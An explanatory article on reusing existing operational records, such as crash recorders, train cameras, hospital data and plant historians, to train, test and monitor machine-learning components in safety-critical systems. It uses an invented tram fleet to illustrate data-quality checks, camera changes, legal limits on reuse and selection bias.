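# Using Existing Operational Data to Improve and Assure Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

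## What operational data are and how learned components can use them

Operational data are the records that a vehicle, hospital, factory or other system produces in normal service, usually for a purpose other than machine learning. A car saves data from the seconds before a crash so that investigators can reconstruct it. A hospital stores laboratory results to treat patients and diagnosis codes to bill for their care. Engineers can reuse such records when they build machine-learning software. This reuse needs the most justification where a mistake by the software can injure someone.

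A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of how such systems can safely include machine learning, lists train brakes, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and chemical plant controls among its examples. A learned component is a system part whose behaviour engineers obtained by fitting a model to data instead of programming it by hand. A typical example is a car's pedestrian detector. Its developers collect camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to the marks.

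Each mark is a label. When engineers later score the detector, they compare its output with the ground truth, the answers they take as correct, such as the box an annotator drew around each pedestrian. Ground truth can be wrong because annotators sometimes omit or misplace a box.

Developers split their labelled data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between versions and settings, and a test set held back to estimate how the chosen version will perform on new cases. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) describes a learned controller for a particle accelerator in Switzerland whose developers split archived signals this way. The training set held about 27 million samples, and the team reserved roughly a million more from each of three operating periods for validation and testing. Safety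 engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that a finished system suits its purpose, and people on joint projects often confuse the two meanings.

Two more terms come from safety engineering. A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic, users and other circumstances for which it is approved; standards call them the operational design domain. A driver-assistance system might be approved only for freeways in daytime and good weather, and its record there would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a snowy night in town. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For instance, an operator might combine brake measurements with the detector's test results to argue that a tram will stop for a person on the track in daylight.

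### Data in place of a specification

A programmer can specify a conventional braking program with a rule, such as applying the brakes when speed exceeds a limit, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for what a pedestrian looks like in a grid of pixels. The National Academies conclude that the specification of a learned component is its training examples.

That specification is always incomplete, because no collection can hold every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly. Examples can also specify the wrong thing. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The fault lay in the choice of photographs, whereas a reviewer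 would have removed that rule if it had been written in code.

A learned component makes errors even when it is trained on well-chosen examples. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent. Safety standards for conventional software anticipate failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The first figure measures misclassified photographs and the second measures subsystem failures, but the National Academies judge the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate the component's mistakes, and the system's designers need to know how often and where those mistakes occur.

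The origin of the data is therefore a safety question. The National Academies observe that machine-learning developers mostly assume the data already exist, whereas safety engineers first set requirements for what to collect. Reuse of operational data follows the machine-learning approach. If nobody set boundaries for the collection, it is hard to define which situations the data cover. An engineer can still write requirements afterwards and check the archive against them, but the archive will lack data for some of them.

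### What systems already record, and why

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring, compliance, debugging and incident investigation as the usual reasons for keeping operational data. In medicine, such records are called real-world data, which the US Food and Drug Administration describes as "routinely collected from a variety of sources" (guidance quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, 2025).

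Operational data differ from data collected on purpose. For *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) set up a laboratory distillation plant and ran 119 experiments. They caused faults deliberately, paired most faulty runs with a matching fault-free one, and had experts annotate each anomaly and its cause. A production plant's archive covers far more running time, but its faults are unplanned and their causes are often unrecorded.

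In cars, the main example is the event data recorder, which saves signals such as speed, braking and throttle position for crash investigators. It uses triggered recording, which means that it keeps data only when a set event occurs, here a crash-level impact or an airbag firing. The original US rule required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second, or about ten readings of each signal. Research later found that five seconds often missed the critical manoeuvre in crashes at intersections, and the road-safety regulator raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or about 200 readings. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases this in for most manufacturers between September 2028 and September 2031. Because these signals describe the car and not the road ahead, even the longer record could not train a detector to recognise pedestrians.

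Aircraft carry crash-protected flight recorders, primarily to help investigators, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023). Airlines can also monitor routine flights, using either the same recorder or a separate quick access recorder. The separate recorder exists because one that suffices for accident investigation may record too few parameters or have too little capacity for a monitoring programme, as the Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* warns.

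The eCFR's *Locomotive image and audio recording devices* requires passenger trains in the United States to have forward-facing cameras by October 2027. The cameras must record at least 15 frames a second, sharp enough to show the position of a track switch 50 feet ahead, and the system must keep at least the latest 12 hours. A railroad that wanted a longer archive would have to copy the footage before the system overwrote it. Railroads may use the recordings to investigate accidents, rule violations and crimes, test whether staff follow operating rules, check for unauthorised people in the cab, and maintain the recorder itself, but the regulation does not list training a learned component as a permitted use.

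Hospitals use the same records for care, monitoring, ordering and billing. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a research database of 431,231 hospital stays, built from the archive of a Boston hospital. Professionals assign its diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, with up to 39 codes per stay. The codes are listed in approximate order of importance, but the billing department has little incentive to make that order exact, so a model that used the first code as the label for the gravest illness would learn billing practice.

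Industrial plants store their measurements, typically temperature, flow rate, pressure, level and run time, in a database called a historian. The International Society of Automation notes that plants commonly filter out noise before storage and compress stretches where a value does not change. Both steps save space, but either could remove a small fluctuation that preceded a fault. Historians and process logs also record control-room operators' manual interventions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing the unexpected* that plants rarely analyse these records. Part of the reason may be that the logs were designed for another purpose.

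### Why engineers want to reuse recordings

The most obvious advantage of operational data is cost, because the operator has already paid for the sensors, storage and running time. The accelerator team, for example, obtained a training set equivalent to more than 63 days of operation from an existing archive. Somebody still has to clean and label the data, which can be most of the work for video.

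Realistic data matter more in a safety argument. Arweiler and colleagues had earlier achieved excellent results with fault-detection methods on data from a simulated chemical process, but the same methods did very poorly in preliminary tests on their real laboratory plant. The simulated data came from a physical model with some artificial noise added, and were much more regular than measurements from real pumps and valves. One comparison on a small plant cannot show how large the gap is elsewhere, but it is a good reason to distrust a detector trained and tested only on simulated faults.

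The third attraction is that the archive may already contain rare events. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) describes real failure data as hard to obtain and sparse even where they exist, and the study had to generate failures in a simulator. Other events cannot be staged at all, such as children running in front of a tram, but a tram company's recordings may already include several cases.

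### An invented tram fleet

This example uses an invented tram fleet and round figures to keep the arithmetic simple. Every tram has a driver. The operator fitted a front camera to each tram for accident investigation, and the recorder keeps a short clip around every hard braking and a random sample of all other footage.

| The invented fleet | Figure |
|---|---|
| Trams | 100 |
| Service of each tram | 10 hours a day, 300 days a year |
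| Service of the whole fleet | 300,000 hours a year |
| Hard brakings | 6,000 a year, or one every 50 hours |
| Footage kept around each hard braking | 20 seconds, about 33 hours a year in total |
| Random sample of the remaining time | 1%, about 3,000 hours a year |
| Cameras | One type at first; 50 trams later receive a new type |

The operator now wants a learned obstacle detector that can brake the tram without waiting for the driver. Such a detector could injure people by missing someone on the track, or by braking hard for a shadow and throwing standing passengers to the floor. The archive could help train it, since it holds thousands of moments in which a driver saw a reason to brake. However, all of the data come from trams driven by humans, and the recorder saved data under a rule unrelated to training a detector.

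### Three uses of the same recording

Suppose one of the 6,000 clips shows a boy stepping out from behind a parked van and the driver braking in time. The operator could use the clip to train the detector, to test it before release, or to help monitor it in service.

The clip is valuable for training because such scenes are scarce. Learning methods tend to gain accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the National Academies favour building the training set scenario by scenario, with an accuracy target for each. Engineers can therefore include every such clip they find, however rare the event is on the street. The training set needs variety and a correct box around the boy in each frame they use, but it doesn't need representativeness, which is how closely the mix of cases in a dataset matches the mix met in operation.

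Testing has stricter requirements than training. The clip can be used for testing only if the developers kept it out of training, because a detector trained on it might score well by memorizing it. The National Academies would go further and have a separate team collect the test data. The operator also needs a more detailed label that records when the boy first came into view, because a detector that finds him a second late may not stop the tram in time.

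Tests also have to produce rates. Lin and colleagues stress that a count of events does not measure performance without knowing how much opportunity there was for the events to occur. The braking clips can show how many of the recorded obstacles the detector finds, but the random hours are needed to estimate how often it would brake unnecessarily in ordinary running. If a trial version raised 30 false alarms in 3,000 random hours, the operator would expect about one in every 100 hours of service, or 3,000 a year across the fleet. That would add 50% to the 6,000 hard brakings that drivers make now, which is probably enough to reject the version.

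Monitoring after release depends mostly on new recordings. The old clip can contribute to a baseline of normal service before the change. To judge the detector in service, the operator must also store its outputs, its software version and any brake command with the video, and must receive all of this soon enough to act on it. The accident recorder has no place for these items because the operator bought it before there was a detector.

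*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses vision-based aircraft landing as its test case, groups runtime monitors, the automatic checks that can run during service, into three kinds. One kind detects departures from the operating conditions, another detects inputs unlike the training data, and the third detects inputs outside what the model can handle. Building and evaluating these monitors also takes representative data, which the archive can help supply. The paper found that systems with such monitors were not yet available enough of the time for safety-critical use.

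The National Academies found little in the research literature, standards or engineering guidance on evaluating learned components once they are in operation. In traffic, at least, some of the ground truth is available quickly. For example, a detector's prediction of where a pedestrian will walk can be checked a few seconds later against where the pedestrian went.

The new cameras complicate all three uses. Once 50 trams carry them, images from half the fleet may differ in colour, sharpness or viewing angle from those in the older archive. The accelerator team had a similar problem because the machine's hardware had changed over the years, and they kept only data from periods whose configuration was representative for their experiments. If the tram operator applied the same rule to the 50 refitted trams, it would have to exclude every earlier clip, including the one of the boy and the van.

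## Checking that old recordings are intact and still fit for use

The tram operator can keep its old clips even though half the fleet has a new camera, because a clip that is unfit for one purpose may be good enough for another. A recording with a wrong clock can't be used to measure how quickly a detector reacts, but it may still contain a good picture of a pedestrian.

ISO/IEC 5259, the international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, defines quality in the same way. Data have quality if they meet an organisation's requirements for a specific context, which Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) shorten to fitness for use in *From Big Data to Fast Data*. The series separates inherent quality, which is the data's potential for a task, from system-dependent quality, which is how much of that potential a particular system can exploit. Sharp video that the training software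 cannot open has high inherent quality but cannot be used for training until somebody converts it. Part 2 of the series, which ISO (2024) describes as a quality model with measurable characteristics, helps an organisation choose what to measure, but the organisation still has to decide which values are acceptable.

Reis and colleagues summarise three limits on a dataset's suitability from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles: ageing, reuse and bias. Data age as traffic changes, so footage from before electric scooters became common contains few of them. Reuse is a problem when the system that produced the data differs from the target system, for example in its sensors or their calibration, as with the new tram camera. Bias arises when data lack variety or contain some cases far too often, as in the tram archive, whose recorder records hard braking disproportionately often.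 Newer recordings can offset ageing, and addressing bias requires analysing the mix of conditions. The specification covers only series-production road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2024), so a tram operator can borrow its methods but would be working outside its scope.

### From a safety requirement to a dataset requirement

Data can only be judged fit for use against a requirement, and in safety work that requirement starts from a hazard. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the steps for a car that must recognise stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the component detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres on the planned path. The developers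 translate this into a score they can compute on a dataset, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many real objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit.

One of the data requirements that follow is for images representative of those from the vehicle's camera, given its type and mounting position. Another calls for samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins gives three or four levels for each of these, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each class in each combination would come to 74,304 images, but the example's whole dataset has about 52,000. Writing the requirement down exposes such gaps, and Hawkins fills the one for heavy rain with synthetic images.

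*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns requirements of this kind into pass/fail tests. The framework, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, starts from nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. One example requires the training and validation sets to contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails, and the team learns that 1,500 images missed the annotation step. Reviewers also trace each dataset requirement back to a requirement on the AI system.

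The tests are easy to automate, but their value depends on well-chosen thresholds. The paper does not show how the threshold of 10,000 annotated frames follows from any safety target, and 10,000 frames from one sunny afternoon would pass. Another example test accepts annotated pedestrians with up to 70% of the body hidden, but rejects a sample at 70.1%. For the tram, this rule would reject the earliest frames of the boy behind the van, which are needed to determine how soon a detector could react.

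A better requirement states its reason. The tram operator might require the video and speed log of every test clip to be synchronised to within 0.1 seconds. A tram at 36 km/h travels one metre in that time, so at that speed the limit keeps the distance error caused by mistiming to one metre.

*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, applies to data in any safety-related system, including trams. It lists 24 properties of data and treats the loss of any of them as a possible hazard. Some have no counterpart among the nine in the Qualcomm framework, such as lifetime (when safety-related data expire) and suppression (which data should never be used again). Its reuse principle requires an organisation to re-establish its safety requirements and evidence whenever data or a system gets a new purpose. An organisation must therefore reassess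 an archive that was adequate for accident investigation before using it to train a detector. SCSC recommends using evidence from past operation where it exists, provided that the past use accurately reflects the intended one.

### Checking each recording

The operator first has to establish where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Files change when somebody trims, converts or re-exports them, and a copy can lose its link to the tram and date it came from. Such faults show up as two files with the same name but different lengths, or as one clip under two names. Duplicates are dangerous because one copy can end up in the training set and the other in the test set, which is a form of data leakage.

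Operators can use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to find exact duplicates and detect later changes to a file. Re-encoded copies have different hashes, so Abbaspour and colleagues point to perceptual hashing, which gives similar codes to images that look alike. Neither kind of hash can detect changes made before it was first computed. If only an altered copy survives, the operator can mark it as altered and perhaps train on it, but cannot restore the original.

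Clock errors are harder to notice. The camera and the speed recorder may each keep their own time, and a clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about 1.7 seconds a day. In *Toward Reproducible Version-Controlled Perception Platforms*, Vizzo, Wiesmann and colleagues warn against confusing synchronised clocks with synchronised triggering. Sensors that share a clock put comparable times on their data but may take their readings at different moments, while a shared trigger makes them take their readings together. For most purposes a shared clock is enough, since an engineer can interpolate the tram's speed at the instant of each frame. Stereo cameras may still need a shared trigger, because they work out depth by comparing simultaneous images.

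If the clocks disagreed, the engineer can look for an event that appears in both records, such as the tram leaving a stop, and shift one record until they match. Comparing a second event some hours later shows whether the clocks drifted. Lost frames are harder to repair. If a video has no recorded time for each frame, software may calculate the times from the frame numbers and the frame rate, a fallback NVIDIA gives in a tutorial on reusing driving footage. At 15 frames a second, 15 lost frames would make the calculated time of every later frame one second too early.

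Calibration is the set of measurements that links a pixel to a direction in space. It covers the lens (focal length and distortion) and the camera's position and angle on the vehicle. It becomes wrong when a mechanic refits the camera slightly tilted, or when someone overwrites the old values with new ones. For example, suppose the camera sits 2.5 metres above the rails and software estimates a person's distance from where the feet appear in the image. An unnoticed tilt of one degree would change the estimate for a person 40 metres away to about 31 or 56 metres, depending on its direction.

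Rails make this fault unusually easy to find. On straight, level track they should always appear in the same place in the image, so a sudden shift shows when the camera moved. Their known spacing also helps engineers estimate the correct angle afterwards, but no calculation can restore the detail lost when a lens was out of focus.

Missing data are easy to overlook because an archive contains no sign of what it never received. SCSC requires a plan for such gaps, which it calls dark data. A recorder may have been off, a cable may have failed, or an import program may have discarded records it could not read. To find gaps, the operator can compare the number of recordings with the number expected from the service record. For example, if a tram brakes hard once every 50 hours and is in service for 3,000 hours a year, it should have about 60 braking clips. If it has only eight, its recorder was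 probably faulty. An engineer may interpolate across a short gap in a speed log, but cannot recover what was in video frames that the camera did not save.

Some faults also look like valid data. SCSC describes a data bus, a line shared by several safety-critical systems, on which a failed transmitter sent random noise. The receivers' error checks were designed for occasional faults, and when noise filled the line, several messages a second passed them by chance. Passing an error check is therefore weak evidence that a message is valid if the error rate was high at the time. Engineers can add plausibility checks, for example that a tram's speed never jumps by 30 km/h from one reading to the next.

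Compression removes information by design. In a plant historian that drops unchanged values, a flat stretch may mean a steady pressure, a frozen sensor or a lost connection, and the stored values alone don't show which. Lossy video compression discards fine detail, and a distant child may appear almost entirely as fine detail. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend training and validating models on both original and compressed data and comparing the results. They also recommend separate tests on rare, safety-critical cases whose results an average could hide.

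An operator that no longer has the uncompressed originals of its old recordings can still run the comparison by taking new uncompressed footage and compressing a copy with the old recorder's settings. This experiment would also address the problem that a detector trained on compressed images may receive uncompressed ones from the camera in service.

Finally, the operator needs to know which hardware and software produced each recording. A camera update can change exposure or sharpening without leaving a trace in the file. Vizzo and colleagues solve this for their research car by keeping a complete description of the platform in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The description includes drivers, network settings, calibration and documentation. Each recording carries a single code that identifies the exact version of that description, so a colleague can later retrieve it and check,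 for example, whether the software had filtered the data.

This works only for recordings made after a team adopts it. For an older archive, the operator has to match clips to workshop records by date, or look for days on which the average brightness or sharpness of a tram's images changed suddenly. Even a correct version code identifies only the calibration file that the software loaded. If someone knocked the camera the day before, the software still loads the same file, although its calibration is now wrong.

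### Permission to reuse

A technically perfect clip may still be unusable because the operator has no right to use it. This problem arises at collection, when an organisation states a narrow purpose to the people it records or accepts a contract that restricts how the data can be used. The file rarely shows these restrictions, so SCSC requires a record of all applicable laws and regulations, and suggests listing the owners of each set of data.

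Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may reuse personal data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the people concerned consent, or a law provides for the new use. Factors in judging compatibility include the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people recorded, and safeguards. The tram operator could argue that accident investigation and accident prevention are closely linked. But passers-by had no reason to expect that their images would be used to train a product, and some of them are children. The operator needs a legal assessment before anyone copies the clips into a training set, because deleting a clip later does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

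Contracts and sector rules can be stricter than privacy law. A camera supplier that stores the footage may have agreed to release it only after accidents, and a staff agreement may forbid any use that could assess drivers. The US rule on passenger-train cameras does not include training among its permitted uses. An operator can sometimes get the missing permission by renegotiating or asking for consent, although it can hardly find every pedestrian in its archive.

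De-identification, the removal or replacement of whatever identifies a person, often makes reuse possible. Abbaspour and colleagues include it as a step in dataset design, citing the European regulation and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as reasons. But de-identification can also damage the data. A detector trained on images with blurred faces might learn to treat the blur as a sign of a person, but the live camera doesn't blur faces. The Boston hospital database introduced earlier shifts each patient's dates by a random amount. Intervals within one patient's record remain correct, but researchers can no longer put different patients in exact time order, which makes gradual ageing of the data harder to study.

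### A detector behind a different camera

A detector learns patterns that come from the camera as well as patterns in the street scene. *Towards Sensor Data Abstraction of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Reichert, Lang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a network had to work out how pieces of an image fitted together. The network seems to have located the pieces by the lens's faint colour fringes, which vary across the picture.

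A change in camera height is a more dangerous example. From a camera 2.5 metres up, the feet of a person 40 metres away appear at a certain angle below the horizon. From a camera half a metre lower, the feet of a person 32 metres away appear at the same angle. A detector that had learned to judge distance from this angle at the original height would place the second person 8 metres too far away. Real detectors also use cues such as apparent size, so the error may be smaller, but the network has no built-in check for whether the camera has moved.

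*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss directly. Two vehicles never meet exactly the same traffic on real roads, so comparing them mixes the effect of the camera with that of the scene. The team therefore used the driving simulator CARLA and recorded every scene with two sets of six cameras at once. One set had the positions typical of a sport utility vehicle (SUV). The other imitated a subcompact car, with cameras 50 centimetres lower, 90 centimetres closer together from front to rear and 20 centimetres closer from side to side. Both sets had the same lenses. The team trained six detectors on 700 scenes and evaluated them on 150 scenes from other simulated towns.

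They then tried to repair the loss with neural rendering, which re-creates a recorded scene from a new viewpoint. For each scene, software fits a neural network to the recorded images until the network can predict the colour and density of every point in the space. To make a new picture, the software follows a line of sight from each pixel of an imaginary camera and combines the colours and densities along it. Moving cars and people have to be handled separately, and the team used existing 3D boxes around them to do this. Before rendering the new view, the software re-creates the original view and compares it with the real recording as a check.

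The scores below are mean average precision in percent. All come from tests on ordinary simulator images from the subcompact cameras.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images re-rendered for the subcompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
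| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Moving the cameras lowered detection scores by 18.5 points on average, and re-rendering reduced the loss to 7.8. Errors in locating objects grew by 0.34 metres on average after the move, and re-rendering cut the increase to 0.09 metres. The effect varied greatly by detector, with StreamPETR losing two thirds of its score and the two BEVFormer versions losing about a sixth or less. Embacher and colleagues attribute the difference to BEVFormer's design, which starts from a fixed grid of points around the vehicle and uses the camera's known position to find where each point falls in the image.

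BEVDet's results show why rendered images are weak test evidence. Re-rendering barely improved its score on ordinary images, yet the same trained detector scored 38.4 on rendered images, about nine points higher. Presumably it had learned traits of the renderer. A developer with only rendered test images would have seen the higher score and concluded that re-rendering had worked. For the other five detectors, the two tests differed by less than four points, but a developer would need images from the target camera to know that.

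Every image in the study came from a simulator or from a rendering of simulator output. Embacher and colleagues leave real bad-weather recordings and lenses such as fisheyes to future work. NVIDIA offers a similar method for real drives that represents a scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs. The company reports gains in precision and recall from an internal project. According to its tutorial, the clean-up software cannot correct a wrong calibration, recover parts of a scene that the reconstruction never covered, or replace validation with the target camera. The method needs synchronised video, calibration and a record of the vehicle's movement, so an archive that failed those earlier checks is poorly suited to it.

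The paperwork can also hide a change of camera. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins reuses German images from a different camera on the grounds that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The requirement also covered mounting position, which that justification does not mention. In the simulator study, the cameras on both vehicles had the same resolution and lenses, and a change of position alone caused the losses.

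### The old tram clips

Fifty of the operator's trams still carry the old camera. For these trams, clips that pass the checks remain fit for all three uses, and the operator can work out any missing calibration data from cameras still in service. For the refitted trams, whether the clips are fit depends on the use.

| Use | Trams with the old camera | Trams with the new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Old clips | Old clips, original or re-rendered, together with new ones |
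| Testing before release | Old clips kept out of training | New-camera clips for the score; re-rendered clips to search for weaknesses |
| Baseline for monitoring | Old images and braking records | Old braking records; new images |

A detector can learn what a running child looks like from images that don't exactly match the new camera, so the operator would have to measure whether re-rendering helps enough to justify the computing time. Embacher and colleagues needed about an hour and a half of computing to fit each scene. At that rate, one year's 6,000 braking clips would take about 9,000 hours, so the operator would probably start with the few that show a person on the track. The tram also has a single front camera, while the study used six around the vehicle, so the software would have less to reconstruct each scene from.

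For the test score, the operator can wait for new footage. The 50 refitted trams produce about 250 braking clips and 125 hours of random footage a month. One month is enough to begin measuring how many obstacles the detector finds. But if the detector raises one false alarm per 100 hours, a month's random footage would contain only one or two false alarms, too few for a reliable rate. A year would bring 1,500 hours of random footage and about 15 false alarms.

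The operator could also run both cameras on one tram for a month and compare re-rendered images with real images taken at the same moments. The tram would brake hard about five times in those 250 hours of service, so the comparison would mostly cover ordinary traffic.

The boy and the van show the difficulty with re-rendered tests. If the new camera sits lower than the old one, it might have shown only the van at a moment when the old one recorded the top of the boy's head above the bonnet, half a second before he stepped out. The label for when he first came into view would then be wrong for the new camera, even if the rendered picture were flawless. If the new camera sits higher, he might have been visible earlier, and the software would have to generate the part of him that the old camera never recorded.

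## Working out which conditions the recordings represent

The archive contains the clip of the boy and the van because the driver braked hard. If the driver had seen the boy early and slowed gently, or had never seen him, the recorder would have kept the scene only if it fell within the 1% random sample. This is selection bias, which occurs when cases enter a dataset for reasons connected with what someone later wants to measure. An engineer who knows the recording rule can correct much of the bias, but not all of it.

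### How a recorder selects

Reis and colleagues distinguish triggers that evaluate each moment on its own from triggers that compare it with the data already collected. The first kind can be rule-based, semantic or error-based. A rule-based trigger applies a condition to a raw signal, as a car's event data recorder does. A semantic trigger uses a model's output, such as the detection of a cyclist or a match between an image and a typed description. An error-based trigger fires when behaviour differs from what was expected. Silent running, in which a model receives live inputs but its outputs affect nothing, can supply such a trigger if the vehicle saves the moments when the model's output differs from the driver's action.

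What a rule-based trigger records depends heavily on its threshold. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice for automated vehicles, points out that without a human driver, the automated system could provide the only first-hand account of a collision. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a review for the UK Department for Transport, puts the SAE threshold for a forward impact at about 1.13 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Chapman judges that this threshold would miss many collisions of low and medium severity, including some that kill or seriously injure people, and suggests 0.5 g for slow automated vehicles.

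A heavy vehicle that struck a pedestrian would not reach even the lower threshold. A 40-tonne tram that hit a 75-kilogram adult at 30 km/h would lose only about 0.06 km/h from the impact. Chapman therefore recommends separate sensors in the body panels, and also triggers for near misses, such as a short time to collision (the time until two objects would meet if both kept their course and speed). However, a system can calculate time to collision only for an obstacle it has detected.

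| Trigger | Example on a tram | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Braking exceeds a set limit | Obstacles the driver avoided gently or never noticed |
| Semantic | A model detects a child near the track | Children the model fails to detect |
| Error-based | Model and driver disagree about braking | Obstacles that both missed |
| Dependent on the dataset | An image looks unlike those already stored | Obstacles too small or faint to make the image unusual |

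Suppose a man in dark clothes stands on the track at night and steps off just before the tram passes. The driver doesn't brake, the model reports a clear track, and the image resembles thousands of others, so none of the four triggers fires. The operator most needs to know about cases like this, because the next man may not step off in time. Only continuous or random recording can capture the scene, since neither depends on anybody noticing him, and somebody still has to find him in the footage.

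A trigger that evaluates each moment on its own also cannot limit repetition, because redundancy and balance are properties of the whole collection. The thousandth clip from the same tram stop meets the rule as well as the first did. Reis and colleagues add that many novelty detectors compare live data with a reference fixed during training. Such a detector keeps saving the same novelty until someone retrains it.

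Reis and colleagues propose a closed loop instead. The vehicle keeps a running summary of the data collected so far and saves a new moment if it would bring the collection closer to a target mix. They specify the architecture but leave its validation in real driving to future work. With this method, the chance of recording a given scene would change from day to day. To correct for the selection later, an operator would have to store that chance with every decision and also record some of the rejected scenes at random.

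### Saying what the recordings should represent

Judging the mix of conditions in an archive requires a description of the mix in operation, which engineers find hard to produce. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical applications in the automotive and telecommunications sectors. Six traced the gap between requirements and data selection to missing requirements on variety and missing criteria for completeness. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another did not know what a requirement to collect data in varying weather meant. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and the study found that selection often follows undocumented habits.

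*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from 19 participants at five companies, who had trouble specifying data, annotations and rare cases, and detecting when a vehicle has left its operating conditions. Both studies are small and share some researchers, so they are better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how common they are.

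Identifying the variables that characterise the operating conditions is a partial remedy. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires a project to identify these variables, such as time of day, brightness and weather, and to make its training and test sets traceable to them. It also notes that the amount of data needed for a given precision is difficult to determine.

### Tagging, comparing and listing the gaps

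*Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) sets out a procedure for datasets on city trucks and trams. Engineers derive the operating conditions from the situations the vehicle must handle and tag the existing recordings in the same terms. They then compare the two and plan new recordings to fill the gaps, repeating the comparison after each round of recording.

Much of the tagging can be automated. Kroth and colleagues use the GPS positions stored with a recording to look up the road's type and width, height limits and junction layout in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. For weather, they point to Open-Meteo, a service that reconstructs past conditions from meteorological models. Both sources can be wrong about a particular moment, because the map may be out of date and a weather model can miss a local shower.

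They applied the map query to two public driving datasets and to the area within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, Germany. The area has 33 roundabouts that trucks can use. The widely used nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, contains four, and TruckScenes, recorded from a truck in Bavaria, contains ten. The search also found 49 tram crossings around Darmstadt, which gave the team a list of places to record.

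Such counts measure variety but not frequency. A tram may pass one crossing 200 times a day and another never, so the operator also needs to know the hours of service in each condition. This is unusually easy to work out for trams, because the timetable shows how long they spend on each stretch of track at each time of day, and weather stations record rain and fog. But neither source shows how many people step onto the track. Kroth and colleagues find that road users and temporary changes such as roadworks are hard to plan for and have to be captured as they occur. The operator's best reference for these conditions is its own random sample.

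The next step is to divide the conditions into cells, such as "rain, night, pedestrian zone", and look for empty ones. The number of cells grows quickly, reaching 1,728 in the stop-sign example, so engineers often check only that every pair of levels occurs somewhere. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, checked pairs of labels in RailSem19, a set of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. The images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs.

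That score is weak evidence of safety. Sahu and Carlan point out that a single image is enough to fill a cell, and they chose the labels by hand. The weather labels in the test images covered sun, rain and cloud but not fog, so the absence of fog did not lower the score. Someone who knows the routes has to review the list of conditions as well as the cells.

An empty cell also needs an explanation. The combination may be impossible, such as a crowd in a tunnel closed to pedestrians, or the gap may point to a fault. For example, if the timetable and weather records show 400 hours of service in fog after dark, the 1% sample should contain about four of those hours. If it contains none, the tags may be wrong or the recorder may be failing in those conditions.

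### Measuring the difference between two mixes

Suppose the tram operator has picked 1,000 test frames, of which 10% show night scenes, while 30% of service takes place at night. A common measure of this mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Here, the night and day shares each differ by 0.2, so the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common, and it equals the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any group of conditions.

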